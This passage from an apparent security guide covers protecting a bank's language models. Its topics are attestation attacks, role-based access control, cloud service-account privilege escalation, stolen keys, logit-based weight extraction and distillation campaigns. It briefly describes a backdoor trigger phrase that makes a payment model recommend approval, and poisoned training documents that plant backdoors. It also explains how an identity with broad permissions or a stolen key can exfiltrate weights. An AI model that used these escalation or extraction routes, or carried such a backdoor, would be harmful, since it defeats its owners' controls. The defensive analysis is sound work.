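4. The bank's key service checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the approved ones.
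5. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

GPUs differ in how they protect their memory. NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU to offer confidential computing, encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU. It blocks the host from reading the GPU's own memory, which is in the same package as the chip, but does not encrypt that memory.

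Attestation works only if attackers cannot extract the signing key from the processor. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered attestation keys from Intel processors by observing the encrypted traffic. An attacker with such a key can present an unprotected machine as a protected one. The researchers also used the keys to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, so a model could run without the protection its owner had checked for.

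Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, used a $50 device to bypass protections from Intel and AMD on servers with an older type of memory. In both cases someone had to install hardware inside the server, and the two manufacturers consider such physical attacks outside the scope of these features. So confidential computing is still useful against a remote attacker who has taken over the host, but the bank has to trust whoever can open the server. It could ask the provider who has that access and how the data centre records each visit.

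Encrypted memory does not protect the bank from hostile code inside the virtual machine, because a malicious pickle that runs there can read the same decrypted weights and customer data as the inference server. An approved hash also does not prove that the software has no flaws.

### Harm through permitted channels

An inference server has to return answers, and an attacker who controls it can hide stolen data in them. The attacker would also need an accomplice or a compromised adviser's account to receive the answers. If each answer carried 2,000 bytes of stolen data, 140 gigabytes would take 70 million answers, but a password would fit in one. Searching outgoing text for known secrets helps only if they appear in a recognisable form. At Hugging Face, according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered once they had worked out how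 the intruder encoded its data.

Isolation also leaves the model's answers unchanged. If the bank's payment model has a backdoor triggered by "harvest ledger reconciled", the phrase will still make it recommend approval inside a micro virtual machine with no internet connection. If the server gives the model another branch's customer file along with an adviser's question, the answer may reveal that customer's debts to the adviser without any data leaving the bank.

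## Role-based access control applied to models

When a member of staff asks to use or change the model, the bank's systems must make two checks. Authentication establishes who she is, for example with a password and a code from her phone. Authorisation then determines whether she may do what she has asked. RBAC is a method of authorisation, so it does not protect against stolen passwords. Anyone who logs in as an adviser gets every permission that advisers have.

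### Why "access to the model" is too coarse

*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) uses banking as one of its examples. A teller who records a deposit and an accounting supervisor who corrects one need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different programs. The paper therefore attaches permissions to transactions, each combining a program with the data it uses, rather than to reading or writing a file.

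Models raise the same problem. When an adviser asks a question, the inference server reads the weights to answer it. Copying the model also starts with reading the weights. A permission to "read the model" would cover both, although the first produces a paragraph of text and the second produces a complete copy of the model. The bank's engineers instead distinguish twelve permissions:

| Permission | What someone could do by misusing it |
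|---|---|
| 1. Query the model | Ask about matters outside her job |
| 2. See token probabilities | Imitate the model with fewer queries |
| 3. Read the weights | Take a complete copy |
| 4. Start a fine-tuning job | Train a backdoor into the model |
| 5. Register a version | Put a harmful artefact up for approval |
| 6. Approve a version | Pass a model that failed its checks |
| 7. Deploy an approved version | Bring back an old version with known faults |
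| 8. Change the system prompt | Alter the advice that every adviser receives |
| 9. Change the filters | Let through answers that the bank meant to block |
| 10. Read conversation logs | See customers' details that advisers typed in |
| 11. Delete a version | Destroy evidence, or the version needed after a failure |
| 12. Read the audit trail | Learn which actions the bank records |

Token probabilities, which a model computes for each possible next token, reveal more about the model than the chosen words do. The system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. The filters check questions and answers separately. The audit trail records who did what to the model.

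Permission 8 is easy to underestimate. If a reviewer approves a version after testing it with one system prompt, a colleague could completely change its behaviour by writing another, without changing the weights or triggering a new review.

### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) described a family of formal models, from a simple base to versions with hierarchies and constraints. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) tried to settle the terminology in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a model that merged the earlier work became a US industry standard in 2004.

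The base RBAC model has four sets: users, roles, permissions and sessions. Two relations connect the first three. User assignment (UA) pairs users with their roles, as in (Maria, adviser). Permission assignment (PA) pairs permissions with the roles that include them, as in (query, adviser). A user can have several roles, and several roles can include the same permission.

A session belongs to one user, who chooses which of her roles to activate in it. A user with a powerful role can leave it inactive during ordinary work, so that a mistake does less harm. This supports least privilege, the principle of giving each identity only the permissions its task needs.

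When a user in session *s* asks to use permission *p*, the system allows the request only if some role *r* meets three conditions:

- *r* is active in *s*
- (user of *s*, *r*) ∈ UA
- (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA

Ferraiolo and Kuhn worded their rules with "only if" so that an organisation could add restrictions. Their example is a trainee who has the supervisor role but may use only some of its transactions.

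If a role hierarchy places "lead engineer" above "engineer", the lead engineer inherits all of an engineer's permissions, and PA has to list only the extra ones. Inheritance can also combine permissions dangerously. A "head of models" role above both engineer and reviewer would inherit permission to train a model and to approve it. Sandhu and colleagues let each organisation decide whether a senior role may break a rule that keeps two roles separate. The 2001 proposal is stricter because its conflict checks include inherited roles. If the bank declared engineer and reviewer incompatible, nobody could become head of models.

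### The bank's matrix

Suppose 60 of the bank's staff work with the model, each in one of five roles:

| Role | Staff | Permissions | Direct grants without roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 45 | Query | 45 |
| Engineer | 6 | Query, see token probabilities, start a fine-tuning job, register | 24 |
| Reviewer | 4 | Query, see token probabilities, approve, change the filters | 16 |
| Operator | 3 | Deploy, change the system prompt, delete | 9 |
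| Auditor | 2 | Read conversation logs, read the audit trail | 4 |

No role assigned to people includes permission to read the model weights. The inference server, the scanners and the fine-tuning jobs read them through service accounts, which are identities for programs.

With 60 people and 12 permissions, the bank would have at most 60 × 12 = 720 direct grants to check. With five roles, it has 60 user assignments and at most 5 × 12 = 60 permission assignments, or 120 entries in total. The actual saving is smaller because most staff need only one permission. The bank would make 98 direct grants without roles, compared with 74 entries with them (60 user assignments and 14 permission assignments).

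Roles help more when something changes. To give all advisers a new permission, the bank adds one entry instead of 45. If an engineer becomes a reviewer, an administrator removes one role and adds another. With direct grants, the administrator would have to revoke two permissions and grant two others. If he forgot to revoke permission to start fine-tuning jobs, the new reviewer could approve models she had trained. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which indicated that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership.

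### Three requests

The formal rule decides the first two of these requests. The third needs an extra constraint.

| Request | Is the role active and assigned? | Does the role include the permission? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser asks whether a customer can defer a payment | Yes, adviser | Yes, query | Allow |
| An engineer tries to deploy the version she has just registered | Yes, engineer | No, only operators deploy | Refuse |
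| A reviewer tries to approve version 7, which she trained before changing jobs | Yes, reviewer | Yes, approve | Refuse, because she trained it |

The reviewer in the last row meets all three conditions, but the bank refuses her request because of separation of duty, which requires different people to carry out the steps of a sensitive action. If she had trained a backdoor into version 7, her approval would remove the best chance of catching it.

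Not all versions of this constraint would stop her. Static separation restricts which roles a user can have. The 2001 proposal defines it by a set of roles and a number *n*: no user may have *n* or more roles from the set. With the set {engineer, reviewer, operator} and *n* = 2, nobody at the bank could have two of those roles. The reviewer satisfies this rule because she gave up the engineer role when she moved.

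Dynamic separation of duty in the 2001 proposal lets a user have conflicting roles but not activate them together. Its formal definition applies to each session separately. Someone with both the training and approval roles could therefore train a model in one session, log out and approve it in the next.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 version fits the bank's case better. Under their rule, the same person may initiate and authorise payments, but she cannot authorise a payment she initiated. To apply this to models, the registry has to record who trained each version and compare that name with the approver's. The bank also has to decide who counts as a model's trainer. That should include whoever chose the training documents, because poisoned documents can plant a backdoor even if somebody else starts the training job.

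The 1992 rule is also practical for a small company where two engineers do everything, since each can approve the other's work. Ferraiolo and Kuhn warn that static separation can be too rigid for commercial use and can cost more than the fraud it prevents. The bank, with six engineers and four reviewers, has enough people to apply both rules.

Neither rule helps if two people conspire, or if one person has two accounts. Sandhu and colleagues note that separation of duty fails unless every user identifier belongs to exactly one person.

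RBAC also does not control the order of operations. Sandhu and colleagues consider this outside its scope and suggest building other controls on top of it. For example, an operator's role lets her deploy models, but the basic rule does not check whether a reviewer has approved the model she picked, so the registry or the deployment software has to check.

Somebody must also be able to change the matrix, and Sandhu and colleagues give this power to separate administrative roles. If nobody can hold both an administrative and an ordinary role, the bank's administrators can assign permissions but not use them. An administrator could still give an accomplice the reviewer role, so the bank should require a second person to confirm any change to the engineer, reviewer or operator roles.

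### Access lists and attributes

By contrast, an access list records who may use each file or other object. This makes it easy to see who can read a model, but finding everything a particular person can do may require checking every object. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of Unix groups. An administrator can quickly find a group's members but generally has to search the whole file system to find its permissions.

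In many systems with access lists, the owner of an object can share it as she likes. Ferraiolo and Kuhn argue that this is wrong for organisations whose staff do not own the information they use. An engineer who fine-tunes a model for a bank should not be able to give a friend in another department access to the weights. RBAC prevents this because she cannot pass on her permissions.

Software described as supporting RBAC can still make permissions hard to review. The 2001 proposal requires a product to list the members of a role but makes listing the role's permissions optional, because many products accepted as RBAC could not do it. The bank should test whether a product can produce both lists before buying it, since the bank's auditors will need them.

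Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request with a rule about the properties of the user, the object and the circumstances. Suppose each of 12 departments has its own fine-tuned model. With roles alone, the bank might need 12 versions of each of its five roles, or 60 roles. With attributes, it could keep the five roles and add one rule:

user's department = model's department

The rule that a model's approver must not be its trainer also compares attributes, so the bank already needs some ABAC. However, attributes are harder to review than roles. To find everyone who can query a model, an auditor has to evaluate the rules for every user, and a wrong entry in the personnel database can grant access without anyone noticing. The best combination for the bank is probably roles for the main duties and a few attribute rules for exceptions. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, supports this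 by letting administrators add conditions to a permission that test values in the context of each request.

### Multi-party approval for weights

Separation of duty assigns different steps to different people. Multi-party approval requires several people to agree to the same step, so that one dishonest employee or stolen account is not enough to carry it out.

Some AI laboratories require more than one person to authorise access to model weights. In a May 2025 announcement, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for such access among its security controls. OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post on the security of its research infrastructure that access to storage containing model weights requires approval from more than one person, and that permissions expire unless renewed. Neither company provides enough detail for an outsider to judge how often approvers refuse requests, or whether a storage administrator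 could bypass approval.

The bank could adopt the same rule for emergencies. If an engineer needed to examine the weights directly, two colleagues would have to approve her request, and the permission would expire after four hours. The approvers would need to see which version she wants and why, because otherwise they would tend to approve everything. Amazon's cloud has an approval service with its own permissions, according to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Multi-party approval*, but the bank would have to confirm that the service covers the operation it wants to protect.

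An inference server has to read the weights whenever it restarts, which can happen at any hour, so it cannot wait for two people to approve. Multi-party approval therefore covers access by people, while programs still read the weights through their service accounts. Anyone who can control one of those programs can read the weights without approval.

### What existing platforms can express

The bank has to translate its twelve permissions into settings in several products, none of which uses the same list.

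#### Kubernetes

Kubernetes, the program that runs the bank's containers, follows the formal model fairly closely. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that a Role lists actions, such as "get", "create" or "update", and the kinds of object they apply to. A RoleBinding gives the Role to users, groups or service accounts within one namespace, a named section of the cluster. Roles therefore correspond to PA and RoleBindings to UA.

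This works well for some of the bank's permissions. For example, if the system prompt has its own configuration object, a Role can let operators update only that object. It works less well for starting jobs, because Kubernetes cannot restrict "create" to particular names, since the new object's name may not be known when Kubernetes authorizes the request.

Kubernetes also has no rules that deny access. Permissions from different Roles add up, so the bank cannot write a Role that prevents reviewers from also being engineers. The bank needs a separate program or a careful person to check every new RoleBinding for conflicts.

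Some Kubernetes permissions grant more than their names suggest. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* (version 1.35) warns that permission to "list" secrets also reveals their contents. Permission to "get" one feature of the machines in the cluster lets a user run commands in every pod on them. An administrator who gives an auditor every permission that sounds read-only could therefore give her control of the inference server. The guidance also warns that if an administrator deletes a user but leaves her RoleBindings in place, an attacker who can create an account with the same name gets her rights.

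Advisers' questions go to the inference server, not the Kubernetes API, so Kubernetes RBAC does not control permissions 1 and 2. The reverse proxy has to control them. It can look up the user's role and refuse any adviser's request for token probabilities.

#### A cloud provider and its model registry

If the bank uses SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, it can set more specific permissions. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* maps each of the service's operations to a permission. But a request for an answer and a request for an answer with token probabilities can use the same operation, so the bank would still need its own check to distinguish them.

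According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI API Permissions*, anyone who has permission to list a type of resource can see all resources of that type in the account, with a single exception for tags. The list does not contain model weights, but a model's name could reveal a confidential project. The bank could keep such projects in a separate account.

The registry's approval step is a larger problem. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* describes a workflow in which changing a version from rejected to approved starts its deployment, and changing a version from approved to rejected deploys the latest version that is still approved. A reviewer can therefore deploy a model with either decision, although the bank's matrix reserves deployment for operators. To keep approval separate from deployment, the bank has to add a step in which an operator confirms the deployment.

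An automated pipeline can also set the approval status. That is reasonable for a routine test, but the audit trail would then record a service account as the approver, and a rule that checks the approver against the trainer would be comparing two different names.

#### A model hub

Hubs that store each model as a repository usually control access to the whole repository. On Hugging Face, for example, members of an organisation have broad roles such as "read" and "write". Anyone who can read a private model can download its weights, and anyone who can write to it can change the weights, the configuration or the chat template. These roles suit a team that develops models together, but none of them lets an adviser query a model without also being able to copy it. The bank should therefore not give advisers access to its private repositories.

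### A role that can only start jobs

Suppose the bank hires a data scientist on a short contract and gives her one permission, to start fine-tuning jobs. Her role does not let her read weights, approve a version or deploy anything. This access appears close to the minimum she needs for her work.

Her jobs run in the same Kubernetes namespace as the bank's release pipeline. The pipeline's service account can read the weights and register, approve, deploy and delete versions. According to the Kubernetes documentation, anyone who can create workloads in a namespace implicitly has the access of every service account there, because a pod can run as any of them. They can also access the namespace's secrets and storage.

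The data scientist's written role contains one permission. Her effective permissions also include whatever she can do through programs she controls:

effective permissions = written permissions ∪ permissions of every service account her jobs can use

She can therefore use six of the twelve permissions, her own and the pipeline's five. This can happen even if every access decision is correct. Kubernetes lets her create a job because she has permission to do so. When the job later sends the registry a request to approve a version, the registry checks the service account, which has permission to approve. The separation-of-duty check also passes, because the registry compares her name with the service account's and they differ.

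Giving the bank's ordinary developers Kubernetes' ready-made "edit" role may not avoid this. The role does not let them view or change roles, but Kubernetes' documentation states that anyone with it can run pods as any service account in the namespace and gain that account's access.

In AWS, a SageMaker job runs under an execution role, which is an identity with its own permissions. As an additional check, a user who starts a job needs permission to pass that role to SageMaker. This helps only if administrators limit the permission to approved roles. AWS advises them to make sure that users cannot pass a role with more permissions than they should have themselves. It recommends against letting users pass any role they choose, because this can lead to unintended privilege escalation.

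The execution role can also be too powerful. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* describes the permissions in its ready-made policy as "fairly broad". The console automatically attaches this policy to new execution roles. The policy lets a job read, overwrite and delete stored files if the name of the file or its storage area contains "SageMaker". Two departments that both use this word when naming files or storage areas could therefore overwrite each other's models.

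A training job needs much less access. According to AWS's *roleArn*, the job has to read its input data, download its container image, save the finished model, and write logs and measurements. The bank can create an execution role with only those permissions, restrict them to the storage for one project, and let the data scientist pass only that role.

In Kubernetes, the equivalent is a separate namespace for fine-tuning jobs, with one service account that has few permissions and only the secrets the jobs need. The Kubernetes documentation describes boundaries within a namespace as weak and recommends separate namespaces for different levels of trust. The bank also has to prevent jobs from creating privileged pods, which the intruder at Hugging Face used to take over the host machine. Kubernetes' built-in pod security standards can block such pods.

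To check the result, the bank's engineers should list every role that can start or change a program, and add to each role the permissions of any service account the program could use. They can then log in with the data scientist's role and start a harmless job that attempts each of the twelve actions on a dummy model. If the job approves the dummy model, the written matrix is wrong.

The corrected arrangement reduces her effective permissions from six to two, not one, because she can still read weights as well as start jobs. A fine-tuning job has to read the original weights, so if she can supply the code that runs in the job, that code can read them too. The bank's six engineers are in the same position, although the matrix gives no person permission to read the weights. The bank can make the matrix accurate by running only training code that a second engineer has reviewed, and by preventing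 the job from sending files anywhere except to the registry's intake area. Otherwise it should record that engineers can read the weights and count them among the people who could steal the model.

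## Where role-based access control fails: broad identities, stolen keys and permitted queries

Once the bank has given its fine-tuning jobs a narrow service account of their own, the written role matrix comes much closer to what people can really do. Its managers might then reason that only authorised roles can use the model, so the model is protected. That argument has three premises:

- Each role grants only what the bank intended.
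- Whoever presents a key or token is its rightful owner.
- Using the model as a role permits does no harm.

An RBAC system checks none of these.

### Identities with more power than anyone intended

Many organisations run their models and AI agents on a cloud provider's managed platform, such as Google's Vertex AI. Much of the work on Vertex AI runs under service agents, which are service accounts that Google creates to give its services access to the customer's data. Most customers never set one up and may not know that these accounts exist.

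*Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes what hostile code could do with a broad identity. The researchers deployed an agent on Vertex AI. It requested credentials from the cloud's metadata service, as the intruder at Hugging Face did, and received those of the service agent. With these, the researchers could read every storage bucket in the customer's project, which is where a customer groups its cloud resources. If the bank kept its fine-tuned weights and customer files in the same project as an agent built to answer questions about staff holidays, that agent could copy both.

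The credentials also gave access to restricted Google repositories containing the service's own software. The agent's token nominally covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive too, but reading them requires a second permission that Google does not grant by default.

An attacker would need permission to deploy an agent, or a victim willing to deploy one the attacker had shared. *Double Agent*, by another security company, XM Cyber, describes two routes from minimal permissions to a powerful service agent, one of them through Google's hosted version of Ray. In earlier research, Unit 42 found a similar weakness in fine-tuning, where custom jobs on Vertex AI ran under a service agent with access to all of the project's storage and its BigQuery analytics datasets.

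Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended". No access check failed, but that does not help a bank whose role matrix says an agent can read only one folder. After Unit 42's report, Google changed how agents are deployed and revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also recommends that customers replace the default service agent with a dedicated service account that has only the permissions the agent needs. Customers have to make this change themselves because, according to XM Cyber, the risky configuration was still the default when it published its findings. Amazon's ready-made policy for SageMaker jobs is also broad, so its customers have similar work to do.

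A dedicated account takes some effort. If the engineers leave out a permission, the agent stops working, and the quickest fix is to go back to the default. The bank can limit the damage if that happens by keeping customer files in a different project from its agents.

### Keys in the wrong hands

Anyone who has an account's key can use its permissions, even if those permissions are narrow. A service that receives an API key normally cannot identify who sent it. The same is true of a model hub token, so someone who steals one can copy or change any model that its owner could.

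Keys often leak because developers leave them in code that other people can obtain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for such keys. A related group breached a software provider and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. These figures do not show how many of the keys gave access to a model.

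Access to a paid model is worth money, and security researchers call stealing it LLMjacking. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* summarises a case from FortiGuard Labs in which an attacker found a long-lived AWS key with full administrator rights. The attacker used it to create a new user in the victim's account and subscribe to expensive models at the victim's cost. Deleting the leaked key would not have removed the new user, so a defender also has to look for every identity created with the key.

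*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a commercial operation that found exposed AI servers, tested them and resold access to them. The researchers' honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Some exposed servers require no key, so this count is better evidence of demand for other people's models than of the number of leaked keys.

The charges run up on a stolen key may be a smaller problem for its owner than the attacks made with it. Anthropic found that a thief used one stolen key for roughly three weeks and attacked other organisations with it during that time. Those attacks would have appeared to come from the victim's account.

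#### Replacing and watching keys

A token that expired after 15 minutes would have cut those three weeks short, unless the thief could obtain another. Workload identity goes further by removing the stored key, so developers have no permanent key to leave in an app by mistake. The cloud platform confirms which program is running, and the model service then issues that program a short-lived token. However, any hostile code inside the program receives the same identity. Unit 42's agent did not need to steal a stored key, because the platform supplied credentials on request. Workload identity therefore protects the bank only if the identity has few permissions.

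The bank can require hardware-bound sign-in for staff. Each adviser has a device with a private key that signs a one-time challenge from the genuine login page, so a thief who has only the password cannot sign in. But once an adviser signs in, the browser keeps a session cookie, which a thief can use without the device. The malware in the fake Privacy Filter repository stole cookies as well as passwords. Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen cookie works, but staff must log in more often.

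Anomaly detection looks for activity that doesn't fit an account's normal use. If the bank's 45 advisers each ask about 40 questions a day, the model receives about 1,800, nearly all during working hours and from the bank's network. Thousands of requests at night from another country would stand out, but 40 extra questions sent during the day from an adviser's infected laptop probably would not.

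If the bank also pays for hosted models, it can set some fixed rules that need less judgement. It can accept the proxy's key only from the proxy's address, block subscriptions to unapproved models and cap spending. A cap might interrupt the service on an unusually busy day, so it should trigger a warning well before spending reaches the limit.

### What scores reveal about the weights

An account's rightful owner also learns about the model from each answer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the idea of copying a model through its prediction interface to 2016 work on linear models, decision trees and small neural networks. *From Models to Services* (2026) divides attacks on today's language models into exact extraction, which recovers some of the weights, and functional imitation, in which the attacker trains a cheaper model on the answers.

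The best-known exact extraction comes from Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. It uses the last step of a language model's computation. By then the model has condensed the text so far into *h* numbers, called the hidden state, and *h* is the hidden width. It multiplies the hidden state *g* by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

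*z* = *Wg*

*W* has one row for each token and only *h* columns. One LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width (*h*) of 4,096, so it computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of 2 shows why this matters:

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt 1, hidden state (2, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden state (1, 3) | Prompt 3, hidden state (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
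| approve | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| refuse | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| refer | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| wait | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 7 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can check that, in all four rows, the scores for prompt 3 equal three times those for prompt 1 minus twice those for prompt 2. For "wait", 3 × 1 − 2 × (−2) = 7. The scores for a fourth prompt would also be a mixture of the first two. If the hidden width were 3, the scores for a third prompt would normally not be such a mixture. The number of independent columns therefore equals the hidden width, as long as the outsider has collected more columns than that.

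In a real model, rounding errors prevent an exact match, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sharp drop in those contributions. This gave the width to within one dimension for five of the six open models tested. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

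The scores also reveal *W*, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity. Doubling every weight in *W* and halving every hidden state, for example, would leave all the scores the same.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on commercial models with OpenAI's permission. For under $20 in total, they recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering their full last layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths.

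In the LLaMA example, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the model's seven billion. The attack also seems hard to extend to earlier layers. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a small model in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could recover them. This result offers an explanation for the difficulty but doesn't prove that the same is true of large models.

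#### How providers closed this route

No commercial interface showed all the scores, but OpenAI and Google let users see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and add a bias to tokens they chose. Users could combine these features to recover every score. Both companies changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), the queries that the attack needed are no longer available for major models.

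The restrictions also affect honest users, some of whom use token biases to keep a model's output within a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest either replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which preserves some of these uses, or rejecting requests that combine biases with probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Withholding probabilities while keeping biases is not enough, because *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that the chosen tokens alone can disclose scores.

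Showing only the top few probabilities may hide less than it seems to. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) concludes that if an interface returns properly normalised probabilities, the uncertainty about the hidden ones is limited to their combined share. If the five visible tokens add up to 98%, all the others total 2%. The visible scores can also disclose details of the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the highest scores retain background details, even ones that the model's task did not involve. It adds that vLLM can return any number of scores, which is another reason for the bank's proxy to refuse advisers' requests for them.

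Another defence adds random noise to the scores. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, but the width remained recoverable even when the noise was as large as the scores. Noise therefore protects the weights better than the width, and noise that large would spoil the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues also showed that a provider could add dummy dimensions to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

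The width of the bank's language model is not secret, because the original model is public. The bank's payment model might be more exposed. If the bank had built it by taking a public model and training only a new final layer to approve or refuse requests, that layer would be the valuable part. *From Models to Services* lists an earlier attack that recovered this kind of layer.

An attacker can also use permitted queries to identify the public model behind a service. *From Models to Services* cites a tool that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, without knowing the system prompt. The attacker could then download the same model and practise attacks on it privately.

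### Copying a model through its answers

Functional imitation doesn't require scores. The imitator collects questions and the model's answers, then trains another model to respond the same way. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when someone does it covertly to a model whose owner forbids it.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities of its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. A second report, in September, raised the number of accused companies and the volumes. An exchange here is one request and its answer, and all the counts are Anthropic's:

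| Accused company | Period | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

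The companies reportedly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Many of these accounts relied on false identities or stolen keys, so the campaigns exploited weak authentication as well as the content of the answers. Stronger authentication would not have stopped every campaign. Anthropic says that some companies bought saved conversations from resellers. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training, so those customers' data went to a company they had not chosen. If the bank sends customer files to a hosted model, it cannot easily tell whether the provider forwards them to another company.

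#### The replies, and the strength of the evidence

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report on a letter from Anthropic to US senators in June and say that Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the allegations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the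 United States used the allegations as a pretext to contain its development.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* raises a different objection, that US developers themselves face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. Those accusations may make their complaint unfair, but they aren't evidence that the copying didn't happen.

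Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies observed. But it competes with the accused companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Other organizations have supported its account. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models, and the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory about such campaigns in September. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory names six companies, including all five in the table, and says that they have extracted billions of tokens since 2024.

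There is therefore good evidence of large-scale copying, though not for the exact counts. It is much less clear how much the copying improved the resulting models. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation.

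### Defences, and what they cost honest users

| Defence | What it hinders | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each account | Fast copying through a few accounts | Large legitimate jobs take longer |
| Identity checks | Accounts under invented names | Slower sign-up, and more personal data to hand over |
| Hiding token probabilities | Exact extraction | They cannot see how close the model came to another answer |
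| Detecting patterns across accounts | Coordinated, repetitive requests | The provider analyses their conversations and may block them by mistake |
| Watermarking | Denying afterwards that copying took place | Small changes in wording |

Per-account limits do little against someone with thousands of accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports the June letter's figures of 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts. Lawfare gives the period as 22 April to 5 June, or 45 days. Each account therefore averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which is no more than a busy employee might need. At its later peak, Alibaba's campaign reportedly sent nearly three million exchanges a day through some 3,500 accounts, or about 860 each. A limit of 200 a day would have stopped that, but 15,000 accounts could have sent the same volume within the limit.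 Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Identity checks make each new account harder to create. Anthropic tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters had most often posed as members of these groups. Honest members must now provide more proof. The checks do not prevent the use of stolen keys or purchased conversations.

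Detection has to look beyond single requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem, since each query looks plausible and suspicious signs build up over many requests. One request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. Resellers hide this pattern by mixing such requests with those of ordinary customers. Providers that promise not to store conversations also have less data to analyse, so better detection may reduce users' privacy.

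Watermarking means slightly favouring certain words according to a secret pattern. Readers don't notice, but the provider can test a long text for the pattern, and might find traces of it in a model trained on many such texts. Those traces would be evidence of copying, but watermarking doesn't prevent copying, and rewriting the answers before training could weaken the pattern. Watermarking also requires a choice of words, which the payment model lacks because it answers only "approve" or "refuse". *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* uses a related idea to alter the scores so that they no longer reveal the hidden width.

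The bank is in a better position than a company selling to the public, because it knows all 60 people who use its model and can give each of them one account. A limit of 200 questions a day would be five times an adviser's normal use. If a useful copy of the lending assistant required 50,000 answers (an assumed figure), a thief with one adviser's account would need 250 days. With all 45 advisers' accounts, they would need less than six days, so the bank should also set an alert on the total number of questions from all accounts.

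## Making a model's answers respect the user's role

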